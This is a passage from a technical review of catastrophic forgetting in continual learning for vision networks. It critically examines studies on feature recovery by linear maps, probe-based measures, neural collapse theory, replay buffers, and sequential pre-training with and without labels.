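The deletion ratio measures change more than loss. If later training halved the strength of every feature, many units would fall below their old averages even though no information had disappeared. The "lost" category has the opposite problem, because almost nothing can fall into it. For a unit that originally responded to 10% of images, guessing its responses by coin flip gives an F1 of about 0.17. Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but this criterion made that result very likely. They acknowledge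 that the boundary is not absolute.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with the pattern and the accuracy on images without it, is more informative because guessing scores 0.5. Two decodable units had balanced accuracies of 0.88 and 0.75, and F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.28.

### What the linear map brought back

Filus and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three sequences: CIFAR-10 in two tasks of five classes, 40 Tiny-ImageNet classes in two tasks of 20, and all 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes in ten tasks of 20. They compared plain training with LwF, EWC and DER++, a version of DER that also trains on the stored images' labels. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original heads.

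| | First task, right after it | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |

EWC has no earlier weights to protect during the first task, so its low starting accuracy must be due to different training settings. Its concept results therefore come from a network that had learned much less to begin with.

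Filus and colleagues plot the deletion ratios and the shares of units recovered but don't list the values, so only the rankings and trends are clear. In the two-task sequences, plain training and EWC had the highest deletion ratios. Applying the map restored many of the deleted units in most settings, and with LwF on Tiny-ImageNet almost none remained deleted. LwF also had the highest share of units recovered, followed by EWC.

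Over ten tasks, the deletion ratio rose with every method. The map lowered it substantially throughout, but the share it regained declined slightly for plain training, EWC and DER++. The separate classifiers also became less accurate for plain training and DER++, but their accuracy barely changed for LwF. So some information became harder to read as training continued, at least for a linear classifier.

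DER++ kept the best overall accuracy with the original heads on the ten-task sequence, but old concepts were easier to recover with LwF. This may be because LwF penalizes changes to the old heads' outputs, which are weighted sums of the features, so the penalty directly protects some linear readouts. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that this kind of penalty tends to work well when old and new images have similar structure, as they do here. But LwF also learned less from each task on the long sequence, so its features may have changed less for that reason.

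Replacing the linear map with a small non-linear network recovered at most three more units and usually did slightly worse. Filus and colleagues infer that the recoverable part of the change is largely linear. But they tried only one such network, and only on the final features, so information could remain in earlier layers or in a form this network did not recover.

### Forgetting as a collapse of accessibility

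Trivedi and Melwani make a stronger claim about their ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment. They describe catastrophic forgetting as a "localized breakdown of functional accessibility", concentrated at the final readout, and deny that the network's representations are destroyed. In their main test, the classifier reset, they froze the final backbone and trained a new linear head on the first task. This raised first-task accuracy from zero to 41.5%, or 76% of the original 54.8%.

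The fall to zero accuracy exaggerates the contrast. Random guessing among the first task's ten classes would give 10%, so the network was presumably choosing among all 100 classes and always picking more recent ones. A head that has not seen an old class for nine tasks can stop predicting it whatever happens to the features. The recovery figure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would lower the recovery to 66%. The reset also scored five points below the paper's linear probe on the same backbone, so the result depends on how the head was trained.

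They offer as further evidence a copy of the weights saved after each task, since every copy keeps its original accuracy. But later training doesn't change saved weights, so their accuracy doesn't show what the final network has retained.

Their geometric results are harder to interpret. By the end of training, the main directions of variation in the first task's features had turned by an average of 79 degrees. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu call the replacement of such directions "erasure". Trivedi and Melwani instead argue that the information survives, spread over many directions. The angle alone does not show which interpretation is right, because features that merely move to other entries of the vector can turn by 90 degrees and still be just as useful to a new linear head.

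To show that the information is spread out, they measured how much of the final features' energy (the sum of their squared values) lies along the K main directions of the original features. A standard ResNet-18's final features have 512 dimensions, so K random directions would capture K/512 of the energy on average.

| K | Measured | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4% | 1.0% |
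| 20 | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| 200 | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| 300 | 58.3% | 58.6% |

The first few directions capture more than chance, so some of the original structure remains or has reappeared. Trivedi and Melwani take the rise with K as the sign of spread-out knowledge, but the share would rise anyway because it has to reach 100% when K is 512. At 300 directions, the overlap is no greater than chance.

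### Why a successful probe does not prove retention

Trivedi and Melwani acknowledge that a successful probe does not by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the old task remains. They credit this warning to a 2020 paper on brain-inspired replay by van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias. Hess and colleagues, including van de Ven, support it experimentally with their exclusion model, a network that never trained on the task but can support nearly the same probe accuracy on it.

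Trivedi and Melwani's layer results illustrate the problem. A linear head on the first group of layers in their final network reached 66.9% on the first task, more than the complete network had ever scored. Early layers can learn general features just as well from later tasks, so a network can score in the sixties on ten CIFAR-100 classes with little or no memory of those classes.

A probe can also succeed on features that have changed a great deal. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that a newly trained probe can compensate for a shift in a language model's representation and so hide it.

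Filus and colleagues' linear map faces the same objections, because a linear head placed after a linear map is just another linear head. If the head has weights C, then

C(Wh + b) = (CW)h + Cb

which is a linear function of the new features h. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, used this property to design a training method. They penalise a network when no linear map can turn its new features back into the old ones, which keeps old classes separable while leaving room for new features. Kim and colleagues rely on the same property when they use the map's remaining error as a measure of forgetting. But a map fitted after training cannot show where the information came from.

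Suppose tigers are the only striped animals in the old task, and also the only orange ones. Later training destroys the stripe feature but teaches the network to detect orange. The map is fitted on the old task's images, where orange predicts stripes perfectly, so it turns the orange feature into the old stripe feature. The stripe unit becomes active again on test images, and the method counts it as recovered. New images of the same classes would not reveal the mistake, because the tigers in them are orange too. Pictures of zebras would, because zebras are striped but not orange.

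The map even gets more training information than an ordinary probe, because it learns from the old network's complete feature vector for each image instead of a single class label. Filus and colleagues did not run a simple control that the two-task sequences would have allowed, which is to train a network on the second task only, fit a map from its features to the first network's, and count how many units "recover". Any units that do cannot have been retained, since the second network was never trained on the first task.

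A more restricted map gives somewhat better evidence on whether lost features survive. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then trained it on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. They aligned its later features with the old ones using only rotation, shifting and uniform scaling, which closed about half the accuracy gap between the old heads and newly trained ones. This kind of map preserves the relative distances between images, so it cannot amplify a weak feature, such as orange colour, to replace a lost one, such as stripes.

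Anthes and colleagues also considered whether new heads perform well because of features learned on other tasks. With a new head, accuracy on a task jumped when the network trained on that task and stayed above its earlier level afterwards, so features from earlier tasks could not fully explain the accuracy. But later tasks can also add useful features, and ruling those out requires a test like the exclusion model.

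### Rotated, faded or gone

Masip and colleagues describe what can happen to a feature in geometric terms. Each feature has a direction in the layer's output and a length, which is the strength of the signal. Later training can rotate the direction or shorten it, which they call fading. They measure how cleanly a linear readout can pick out feature i by its "allocated capacity":

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

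where φᵢ is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all features, including i. A capacity of 1 means that no other feature interferes.

Two features with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a capacity of 1. If the first vector shrinks to half its length, a new head can read that feature just as well by doubling its weight. If the second vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the first feature has a capacity of 0.74, which falls to 0.41 when its vector is halved. A head that amplifies the weakened feature also amplifies the interference from the second. Fading therefore does little harm to an isolated feature but can make an overlapping one hard to read.

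Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to analyze a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that shares its units across several saved copies of a network but learns a separate direction for each copy. They then rebuilt each old task's head from the later directions of its features, weighted by their original importance. This should have restored the accuracy if the features had only rotated. It did for the first task, which shared features with the second, but only marginally for the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

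Gu and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. As the network learned more CIFAR-100 classes, the number of directions with large variation grew under joint training but not under plain sequential training. Under sequential training, variation shrank along the directions that had separated the old classes.

These results look less favourable than those of Filus and colleagues, but the two are compatible. A fitted linear map can amplify faded features and draw on new ones, whereas Masip and colleagues did not retrain their rebuilt heads on the old labels. That makes their test stricter, although it could also fail because the crosscoder missed something. The experiment is small, and they call it preliminary.

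"Forgetting" a class-discriminative feature can mean at least three things. If the feature has only been rotated, a new linear head recovers it completely, so the network has not forgotten it by the definition used here. If the feature has faded among overlapping ones, or survives only in earlier layers, a linear head on the final features can no longer fully recover it. It then counts as at least partly lost, though fine-tuning might restore it quickly. If the feature is gone from every layer, the network has to learn it again.

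Yoon and colleagues measured the 6.0-point fall on ImageNet using newly trained linear heads, so rotation alone cannot explain it. But their results, including those from fine-tuning, cannot show whether the features were gone or had only become harder to read.

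## Why the separation between old classes decays

Masip and colleagues found signs that old features fade during later training, but did not explain why. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Asymptotic Analysis of Shallow and Deep Forgetting in Replay with Neural Collapse*. They call a fall in output accuracy "shallow" forgetting and a fall in linear-probe accuracy "deep" forgetting. They argue that by the end of training on a new task, a supervised network represents old classes like classes it has never seen, and any remaining separation between the old classes lies in directions of feature space that training no longer maintains.

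### Neural collapse and the active subspace

When a classifier goes on training after it already fits its training images perfectly, its final features tend towards neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho first described in 2020. It has three properties that matter here:

- All training images of a class shrink to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(K − 1).
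- The head's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.

With three classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle. The triangle lies in a plane, so the means span only two dimensions, however long the feature vector is. In general, the means of K classes span a space of K − 1 dimensions, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the active subspace. After a ResNet-18 has trained on a task of ten classes, the active subspace has nine of the 512 feature dimensions, leaving 503 outside it.

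All the head's weights lie in the active subspace, so moving an image's features along those 503 dimensions changes no class score and therefore doesn't change the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that training stops affecting features outside the active subspace. This inference is less secure for old images than for current ones. All images pass through the same weights, so an update that moves current images' features within the active subspace can also move old images' features outside it. The effect should be small once the loss is close to zero, because the updates are then small too.

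### Old classes as classes never seen

The central hypothesis is that forgotten classes behave like out-of-distribution classes, which were never in the training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues count a class as out-of-distribution if its average feature vector has no component in the active subspace.

To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks without storing old images. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each class mean lay in the active subspace. Shortly after each switch to a new task, this amount dropped sharply for the old classes, to the same level as for classes from future tasks.

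This is good evidence that old classes come to resemble unseen classes within the active subspace of the current task. It doesn't show that they do so in every respect, because the test ignores everything outside that subspace, where the remaining signal should lie according to the theory. The exclusion experiment of Hess and colleagues is a more complete test, since their probe could use all the features. By the end of their sequence, having trained on a task raised probe accuracy by only about one point, so the hypothesis nearly held there.

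### How the remaining signal shrinks

Weight decay is a common way to limit overfitting. At every training step, it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If the loss no longer affects features outside the active subspace, weight decay is all that still changes them. The mean of an old class then shrinks towards zero:

μ(t) = vᵗ μ(0), with v = 1 − ηλ

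Here t is the number of steps since the features reached neural collapse, and μ(0) is the part of the old class mean that lay outside the active subspace at that point.

To measure how well two old classes are separated, Lanzillotta and colleagues divide the squared distance between their means by the total variance within them. The squared distance shrinks in proportion to v²ᵗ. So does the variance outside the active subspace, but the variance inside it does not shrink. It grows or falls with β, the squared length of the current class means. Leaving out constants, this gives

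separability ∝ 1 / (β/v²ᵗ + 1)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the weight decay is 0.0005 and β stays at 1. Then v is 0.99995, and after 20,000 steps v²ᵗ is about 0.135. The expression falls from 0.50 to about 0.12 as tiny reductions at each step add up. These values are not accuracies.

The shrinkage is much slower with the settings used in practice. Lanzillotta and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 and roughly 16,000 steps per task for their main CIFAR-100 runs with ResNet-18. With β at 1, the expression would fall only from 0.50 to 0.42 during one task. Hess and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps per task with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005, so by this formula the signal would shrink by about 0.05% per task. Yet their network quickly lost nearly everything specific to each task, which weight decay cannot explain.

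Most of the damage in that experiment probably occurred earlier, while the network was still reorganising its features for the new task. The theory does not cover this phase, which Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge is likely central to the onset of forgetting.

Shrinkage alone also need not make classes harder to separate, because a new linear head can compensate with larger weights, as it can when an isolated feature fades. The expression above still falls because it includes variance inside the active subspace as noise, even though a linear head can ignore those directions. The expression comes from a lower bound on separability, and that bound can fall while separability stays the same.

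Real probes do not always find the ideal head. Lanzillotta and colleagues used a standard penalty on large weights when training their probes, and Hess and colleagues trained theirs for a fixed 100 epochs. Both choices make faint signals harder to use. The theory therefore plausibly explains a measured fall in probe accuracy, but gives a weaker reason to think the information is gone.

### The two effects of weight decay

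Weight decay shrinks the old signal, but it also limits β, whose growth makes old classes harder to separate. In the example, if β rose from 1 to 7.4 without weight decay, separability would fall as much as it did over the 20,000 steps. Whether weight decay helps or harms old classes therefore depends on how much β would have grown without it.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that β rose from task to task when each task brought new classes, but stayed stable when the set of class labels was fixed. They attribute the rise to the head, where the weights for new classes start much smaller than the trained weights for old ones and disturb the balance each time. When they started the new weights at the same size as the old ones, β stopped rising.

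But forgetting and accuracy hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a stable β should have preserved more separation between old classes. Either β grew too little to matter, or the formula leaves out the main cause of forgetting in practice.

### What a small replay buffer preserves

The old images that a replay network stores are known as its buffer. To describe their effect, Lanzillotta and colleagues model an old class's features as a mixture. A share π behaves like a class in the current training data, and the rest behaves like a class the network has never seen. As training continues, separability then approaches a level proportional to

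r² = π² / (1 − π)²

This is above zero whenever π is, so they conclude that any non-empty buffer guarantees some lasting separation. The guarantee can be very weak, since r² is 1 when π is 0.5 but only 0.012 when π is 0.1. It also follows almost directly from the assumption that even the smallest buffer keeps part of each old class in the active subspace. They do not derive π from the number of stored images, and they contradict themselves on whether its effect grows faster or slower than the buffer.

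The model also relies on the assumption that a larger buffer always raises π. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* shows that, in linear regression, forgetting can rise as the number of stored examples grows, and replaying randomly chosen examples can be worse on average than replaying none. A small neural network behaved similarly. These results give some reason to doubt the assumption, but they don't refute the model because they don't concern the separation of classes.

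In experiments on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB, Lanzillotta and colleagues report that small buffers were enough to protect linear-probe accuracy, while output accuracy kept improving until the buffer held nearly all the old images. In their slides for the 2026 version, *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2026), they conclude that large buffers are unnecessary for preserving the geometry of the features.

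They plot most of these results without printing values. The values they do print come from a harder variant, in which they split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and passed the final features through a bottleneck of ten numbers. The buffer held 5% of the old images, or 25 per class. The table gives the fall in accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points.

| | Output accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy |
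|---|---|---|
| One head, new classes in each task | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| One head, same labels in each task | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Separate head for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

Probe accuracy fell less in every row, but it is hard to say that forgetting was prevented when accuracy still fell by 26 or 35 points. The bottleneck probably made the forgetting worse, since ten numbers leave little room to separate 100 classes. With separate heads, the gap between the two measures was only 3.6 points, which is within the reported variation between runs.

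### Why the head needs more stored images

The gap exists because the head cannot learn the full range of a class from a few stored images. In a hypothetical example, neural collapse has moved all the stored cat images to (1, 0) and all the stored dog images to (−1, 0), and the head predicts "cat" whenever x + ky is positive. Since y is zero for every stored image, any value of k classifies them all correctly, so training on them cannot determine which value is best.

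Suppose the other cats are spread evenly between (1, −2) and (1, 2). The head classifies all of them correctly with k = 0, but labels a quarter of them as dogs with k = 1. A linear probe trained on all the labelled cats and dogs would learn a small k, so the features are still separable, but the stored images do not determine where the boundary should go.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this by building linear classifiers directly from the means and variances of the classes in Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored how the features vary within classes. It dropped further when they also replaced the true class means with those of the stored images, which lie too far from the centre. When they took both means and variances from the stored images, the classifier did worse than the network's own head.

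An experiment by Hess and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They stored the network's earlier outputs along with 20 images per class, as DER does, and found that this mostly reduced forgetting in the head. The stored outputs contain more information than a class label, so they may have stopped the head from fitting a few images too closely.

### The conflict with Hess and colleagues

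Hess and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with a buffer of almost the same size, which held 20 of the 500 images in each class (4%). Relative forgetting (the share of the gain from a task that is later lost) was at least as high in the representation as at the output on every task except the first.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Output accuracy starts from chance and gains more from training on a task than probe accuracy does, so it can fall much further even when both lose the same share of their gain. In that case, Lanzillotta and colleagues would report a large gap between the two accuracies, while Hess and colleagues would report none.

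The set-up explains some of the remaining difference. Hess and colleagues gave each task its own head and had the network choose only among that task's five classes. This matches the last row of the table, where the gap was small even in absolute terms. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although Lanzillotta and colleagues do not report the accuracies before each task, which are needed to calculate relative forgetting.

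Researchers still disagree about what replay preserves. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the buffer as an anchor for old features, but in the exclusion experiment, replay mainly improved features that the tasks share. Anchoring old features and improving shared ones both keep old classes separable, so separability alone cannot show which one replay does.

DER's failure to protect the first task in Yoon and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is consistent with the theory. DER's buffer was too small to hold an image of every class, so the theory's guarantee does not apply to most of the task's classes.

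### A bound for every layer

The theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues covers only the final features, whereas that of Kim and colleagues covers every layer. If h(x) is a layer's output for image x right after the old task and h′(x) is its output after later tasks, their measure of the mismatch that remains after the best linear map is

D = min over T of max over x of ‖h(x) − T h′(x)‖

where T is any linear map and x ranges over the old task's images. Their main theorem states that

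D ≤ μcR · (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest old feature vector in the layer, and ω is the relative movement of the features one layer earlier, as before. The constants μ and c, both at least 1, depend on how much the layer's weights and activation function reduce the signal.

The proof splits the error into a part from the changed weights and a part from the changed inputs to the layer. A map that fully restores the old weights removes the first part but may amplify the second. Kim and colleagues therefore restore only a fraction of the old weights, 1/(1 + ω²), which produces the expression in the theorem.

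They assume that a linear map can restore the old weights, and they confirm this by experiment. This is expected for layers with as many inputs as outputs, because almost every square matrix has an inverse, which guarantees that a suitable map exists.

D can never exceed R, because a map that sends every new feature vector to zero has an error of exactly R. As ω grows, the bound levels off at μcR, which is at least R because μ and c are at least 1. The bound is informative only while ω is below 1, so it can't explain why forgetting stops at a particular level.

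### Predictions for depth and width

Kim and colleagues derive two predictions about depth, the first being that layers with larger features should eventually forget more. In their nine-block ResNet, R grew roughly linearly from the first block to the last. On ImageNet, differences in R accounted for 84% of the variation in how much probe accuracy the blocks lost.

However, doubling every feature in a layer doubles both R and D without making the classes any less separable. The correlation may exist only because feature size and forgetting both increase with depth.

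The second prediction is that deeper layers should reach their plateau sooner, because each layer receives the changes from all the layers before it and adds its own. This reasoning is more convincing than that behind the first prediction, and the experimental results matched the prediction. Ramasesh and colleagues had already found that deeper layers are disproportionately responsible for forgetting.

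The theory assumes that the weights of a wider network change less on each task, relative to their size. The maximum speed of forgetting is then proportional to m⁻ᵃ, where m is the width and a is a positive constant. If a were 0.5, a network four times as wide would have half the maximum speed of forgetting. The wider networks plateaued later, which is consistent with this prediction, but Kim and colleagues tested only three widths (8, 16 and 32 channels). They located each plateau from the first peak of a smooth curve fitted to the measurements, so the exact times are uncertain.

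The measure D has better support than the bound. It accounted for 88% of the variation in lost probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet. A small D means that a linear head can produce nearly the same scores as before, but a large D is harder to interpret because D depends on the worst-fitting image and counts changes in features unrelated to the classes.

Measuring how far features move without first aligning them is less reliable. *Geometry of Forgetting* (Kazanskii, 2026) measured how far each image's features moved between successive epochs and used this distance to predict which images the network would then misclassify. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on three simple datasets but only 0.51 on Tiny-ImageNet.

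Kim and colleagues also compared the final network with a randomly initialised one. The final network's features were much closer than the random network's to those from right after the first task, which they interpret as evidence that the final network retained substantial information. But a random network has not learned to recognise anything, so a network trained only on the other 49 tasks would have been a better comparison. Its features might also have been close to those of the first-task network.

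### Training without labels

Neither theory explains why the label-free models in Yoon and colleagues' study usually improved on the first task, as measured by a linear probe. Lanzillotta and colleagues define the active subspace by the means of labelled classes, and their proof requires the weights of a classification head to align with those means. SimSiam and SimMIM use neither class labels nor a classification head during pre-training.

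The proof also requires a training loss close to zero, which masked image modelling cannot reach because the visible patches do not fully determine the hidden ones. SimMIM's output layer predicts hundreds of pixel values for each patch, so it may use every direction in feature space, leaving no unused directions in which old information could fade.

The inequality of Kim and colleagues does not involve labels, so it might apply to label-free training. But they derive it for simple feed-forward networks trained on labelled tasks, and they test forgetting only with supervised training. D also increases whenever features change in a way that a linear map cannot undo, even if the features improve. A masked model that learns much better features for the first task could therefore have a high D while its probe accuracy rises.

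## Sequential pre-training with and without labels, tested on many datasets

Yoon and colleagues tested transfer on one held-out task, whose photographs closely resembled those of the earlier tasks. In *How Well Self-Supervised Pre-Training Performs with Streaming Data?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested transfer on 12 separate datasets, including food, aircraft, textures and pets, and compared sequential with joint training throughout. They pre-trained more than 500 models, all with convolutional backbones. Most of the label-free models used MoCo-v2, a later version of the contrastive method MoCo.

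They divided the pre-training images into chunks and trained on one chunk after another. ImageNet-1K gave four chunks of about 320,000 images, and label-free training lasted 200 epochs on each. The chunks differed from one another to varying degrees in four kinds of stream:

- Random chunks: every chunk contains all 1,000 classes, with different images each time.
- Random classes: every chunk contains 250 classes chosen at random.
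- Distant classes: every chunk contains about 250 classes that are far from the other chunks' classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings.
- Domains: every chunk contains about 48,000 images in one style (photographs, paintings, sketches or clip art) from a dataset called DomainNet.

The main test was a linear probe on each of the 12 datasets. A few-shot test on 11 of them used a frozen backbone and five labelled images for each of five classes. The third test was object detection on Pascal VOC, which requires locating objects in a photograph as well as naming them. Only this test fine-tuned the backbone.

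### The gap to joint training

The label-free networks kept improving as new chunks arrived and stayed close to joint training on the two random streams. The supervised networks gained little after the first chunk. The table gives the average linear-probe accuracy of joint training minus that of sequential training, in percentage points.

| | 2 chunks | 3 chunks | 4 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chunks, supervised | 2.26 | 3.27 | 4.83 |
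| Random chunks, label-free | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Random classes, supervised | 6.51 | 10.25 | 11.59 |
| Random classes, label-free | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
| Distant classes, supervised | 9.49 | 11.92 | 12.88 |
| Distant classes, label-free | 2.34 | 3.81 | 4.62 |

Hu and colleagues used one random split for each of the first two streams, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The difference between supervised and label-free training is much larger.

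The supervised gap on random chunks is surprising because all four chunks have the same classes and the same kind of images, so a change in the data cannot explain it. Hu and colleagues replaced the classification head with an untrained one at every chunk, even when the classes stayed the same. An untrained head sends poorly directed updates into the backbone at first, which may damage existing features. The network may also have overfitted to the 320 or so images per class in the latest chunk. Whatever the cause, new classes probably account for less than the full 11.59-point supervised gap on the random-class stream.

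Hu and colleagues recommend sequential training partly because it is faster. On the fourth chunk, it took 16.6 hours, compared with 66.6 hours for joint training on all four chunks. But the whole sequence took 66.3 hours, almost as long as the final joint run. Sequential training saves time only if the alternative is to retrain from scratch whenever a chunk arrives, which would take 161 hours in total. The similar training times also mean that the final networks had processed about the same number of images, so extra training cannot explain why sequential and joint training performed almost equally well on the random streams.

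Label-free methods also do not always come close to matching joint training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* reports that Barlow Twins and another label-free method perform markedly worse when trained on four separate chunks of a 100-class subset of ImageNet than when trained on all the data together.

### Streams with larger shifts

Label-free training fell 4.62 points behind joint training on distant classes, averaged over four orders of the chunks. Hu and colleagues reduced the gap to 3.17 points by adding the weight penalty MAS, which needs no labels, and to 2.10 points by also storing 10% of every old chunk for replay. They describe the result as comparable to joint training, but these measures removed only slightly more than half the gap. The replay memory was also large, with about 96,000 images by the fourth chunk, compared with 200 in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

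BYOL, a siamese method, showed the same pattern on distant classes, with a visible gap that was much smaller than the supervised one. Masip and colleagues cite other work in which BYOL became unstable under plain sequential training. They also note that label-free training can be unstable when each task has a small dataset, which may explain why BYOL did better with chunks of 320,000 images.

The domain results depend on which styles the stream includes. With the four styles listed above, sequential label-free training was slightly better than joint training on average in the few-shot test, and ahead on 6 of 11 datasets. Hu and colleagues then added a fifth style, "quickdraw", made up of rough line drawings with almost no texture. With quickdraw included, sequential training fell clearly behind, and quickdraw caused the largest drop in all five orders they tried. Replaying 10% of the old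 images removed most of the gap.

To test a longer stream, Hu and colleagues added 1,000 classes to ImageNet-1K and split the resulting 2.29 million images at random into eight chunks. The gap grew with the number of chunks both with and without labels, though it remained much smaller without them. Four chunks may therefore be too few to show how label-free training would behave over a long period.

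The contrastive loss may help explain why random new classes do so little harm. It ended each chunk near 6.6, then jumped at the start of the second chunk to 7.1 for random chunks, 7.2 for random classes and 7.4 for distant classes. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the shift in the data. But random chunks have no such shift, so most of the jump must have another cause, such as a return to a high learning rate or partial memorisation of the first chunk. The loss was only 0.1 higher for 250 new classes than for new images of old classes. For MoCo-v2, as for SimMIM in the scaling experiments of Xie and colleagues, a new set of similar classes seems to differ little from more images of the old ones.

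### Why label-free networks may forget less

Hu and colleagues examined forgetting by running images from the first chunk through the network again after each later chunk. They compared the new features with the original ones using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X and Y are the two networks' feature vectors for the same images, after subtracting the average vector. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if they have little in common.

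Label-free features changed less than supervised ones on all three ImageNet streams. On distant classes, MAS with replay kept the similarity to the original features above 0.9. Hu and colleagues also measured how similar each sequential network was to the jointly trained one. After two distant chunks, this similarity was about 0.4 for supervised training, 0.7 for label-free training and 0.9 for label-free training with MAS and replay.

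CKA mostly reflects the directions in which features vary most. A feature that separates two similar dog breeds may account for very little of the total variation, so a network could lose it and still score above 0.9. After four chunks, the network with MAS and replay was still about two points worse than joint training, although their features were nearly the same by CKA. Hu and colleagues also measured backward transfer on the old chunks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they conclude that label-free training forgets less. But they did not train a comparison network without the old chunk, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from that chunk. Hess and colleagues found that, for Barlow Twins, accuracy on an old task can rise even while the gain from training on it disappears.

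They suggest that label-free training forgets less because it finds flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Near a minimum, moving one weight by a distance d raises the loss by about ½cd², where c is the curvature. If later training moves the weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when c is 2 and by 0.1 when c is 20, so the same change would cause ten times as much forgetting at the sharper minimum.

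Hu and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they made 50 small random changes to the weights and recorded the lowest nearest-neighbour accuracy on first-chunk images. Second, they moved the weights in a straight line from their values after the first chunk to their values after the second and measured the loss along the way. The loss changed more slowly for label-free training, and on random chunks the label-free network even improved steadily along the line.

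Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is strong evidence that flatness causes the difference. Fifty random changes sample very little of a space with millions of weights, and later training does not move the weights in a random direction. The straight line does follow the actual direction, but it ends at the network trained on the second chunk, so a small change in loss there only means that the network forgot little, which is what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The effect of flatness also depends on how far the weights move. *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021), which introduced LUMP, also found a flatter and smoother loss for label-free training, so the association itself appears in more than one study.

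A second reason, according to the survey by Masip and colleagues, is that label-free features are less tied to particular classes and use more dimensions. Hu and colleagues also found some support for this, as the variation in their label-free features was spread more evenly over the 2,048 dimensions than in the supervised features. This difference would also be expected if the supervised features had moved towards neural collapse. These explanations are compatible, and no experiment here distinguishes between them.

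### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

The supervised results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, whose supervised network became steadily easier to fine-tune on T9. But Hu and colleagues mostly froze the backbone. The simplest explanation is that the supervised features became no more useful to a linear head, while the weights became a better starting point for fine-tuning.

The detection test partly supports this explanation. On distant classes, label-free sequential training was 4.62 points behind joint training with a linear probe but only about one point behind in detection, where the whole backbone trains on the new task. Fine-tuning therefore seems to repair much of the loss measured with a frozen backbone. But the two numbers use different scales, and detection rewards features that record location. The comparison also involves label-free networks, whereas the conflict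 is about supervised ones.

Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*. They pre-trained networks on two parts of ImageNet in turn, with or without labels, and fine-tuned them on VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks. Each task had only 1,000 labelled images for training and validation, compared with about 128,000 per task in Yoon and colleagues' study. They also trained networks on the VTAB tasks from random weights, a baseline that Yoon and colleagues did not include. On natural photographs, pre-training raised accuracy by roughly half to two-thirds relative to this baseline, so accuracy on those tasks clearly depended on what the network had already learned.

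In one experiment, a network was pre-trained on 398 animal classes and then on 602 artefact classes. The second stage helped it learn SUN397, a dataset of scenes, more efficiently, but made it perform worse on Oxford Pets. Forgetting can thus reduce transfer even after fine-tuning, at least when labels are scarce and the new task resembles the old data.

Longer pre-training on the second part improved transfer for the label-free networks but reduced it for the supervised ones. The decline was not specific to sequential training, and Galashov and colleagues suspect overfitting. The decline still shows that fine-tuning the backbone is not enough to make supervised networks improve with further training.

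The amount of initial training is probably the other important difference. The first chunk in Hu and colleagues had about 320,000 images, roughly 25 times the 13,000 or so that Yoon and colleagues used for pre-training on T0 (a tenth of that task's images). In Galashov and colleagues' other experiment, which went from 100 ImageNet classes to the remaining 900, the supervised network trained on the first 100 for 90 epochs. It processed about 11.5 million images before moving on, compared with 0.8 million in Yoon and colleagues. A network that is already well trained at the start of the sequence has less room to improve and more learned features to forget. The rise that Yoon and colleagues found may therefore occur only in supervised networks early in training, even when the test is fine-tuning.

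### When more pre-training data hurts

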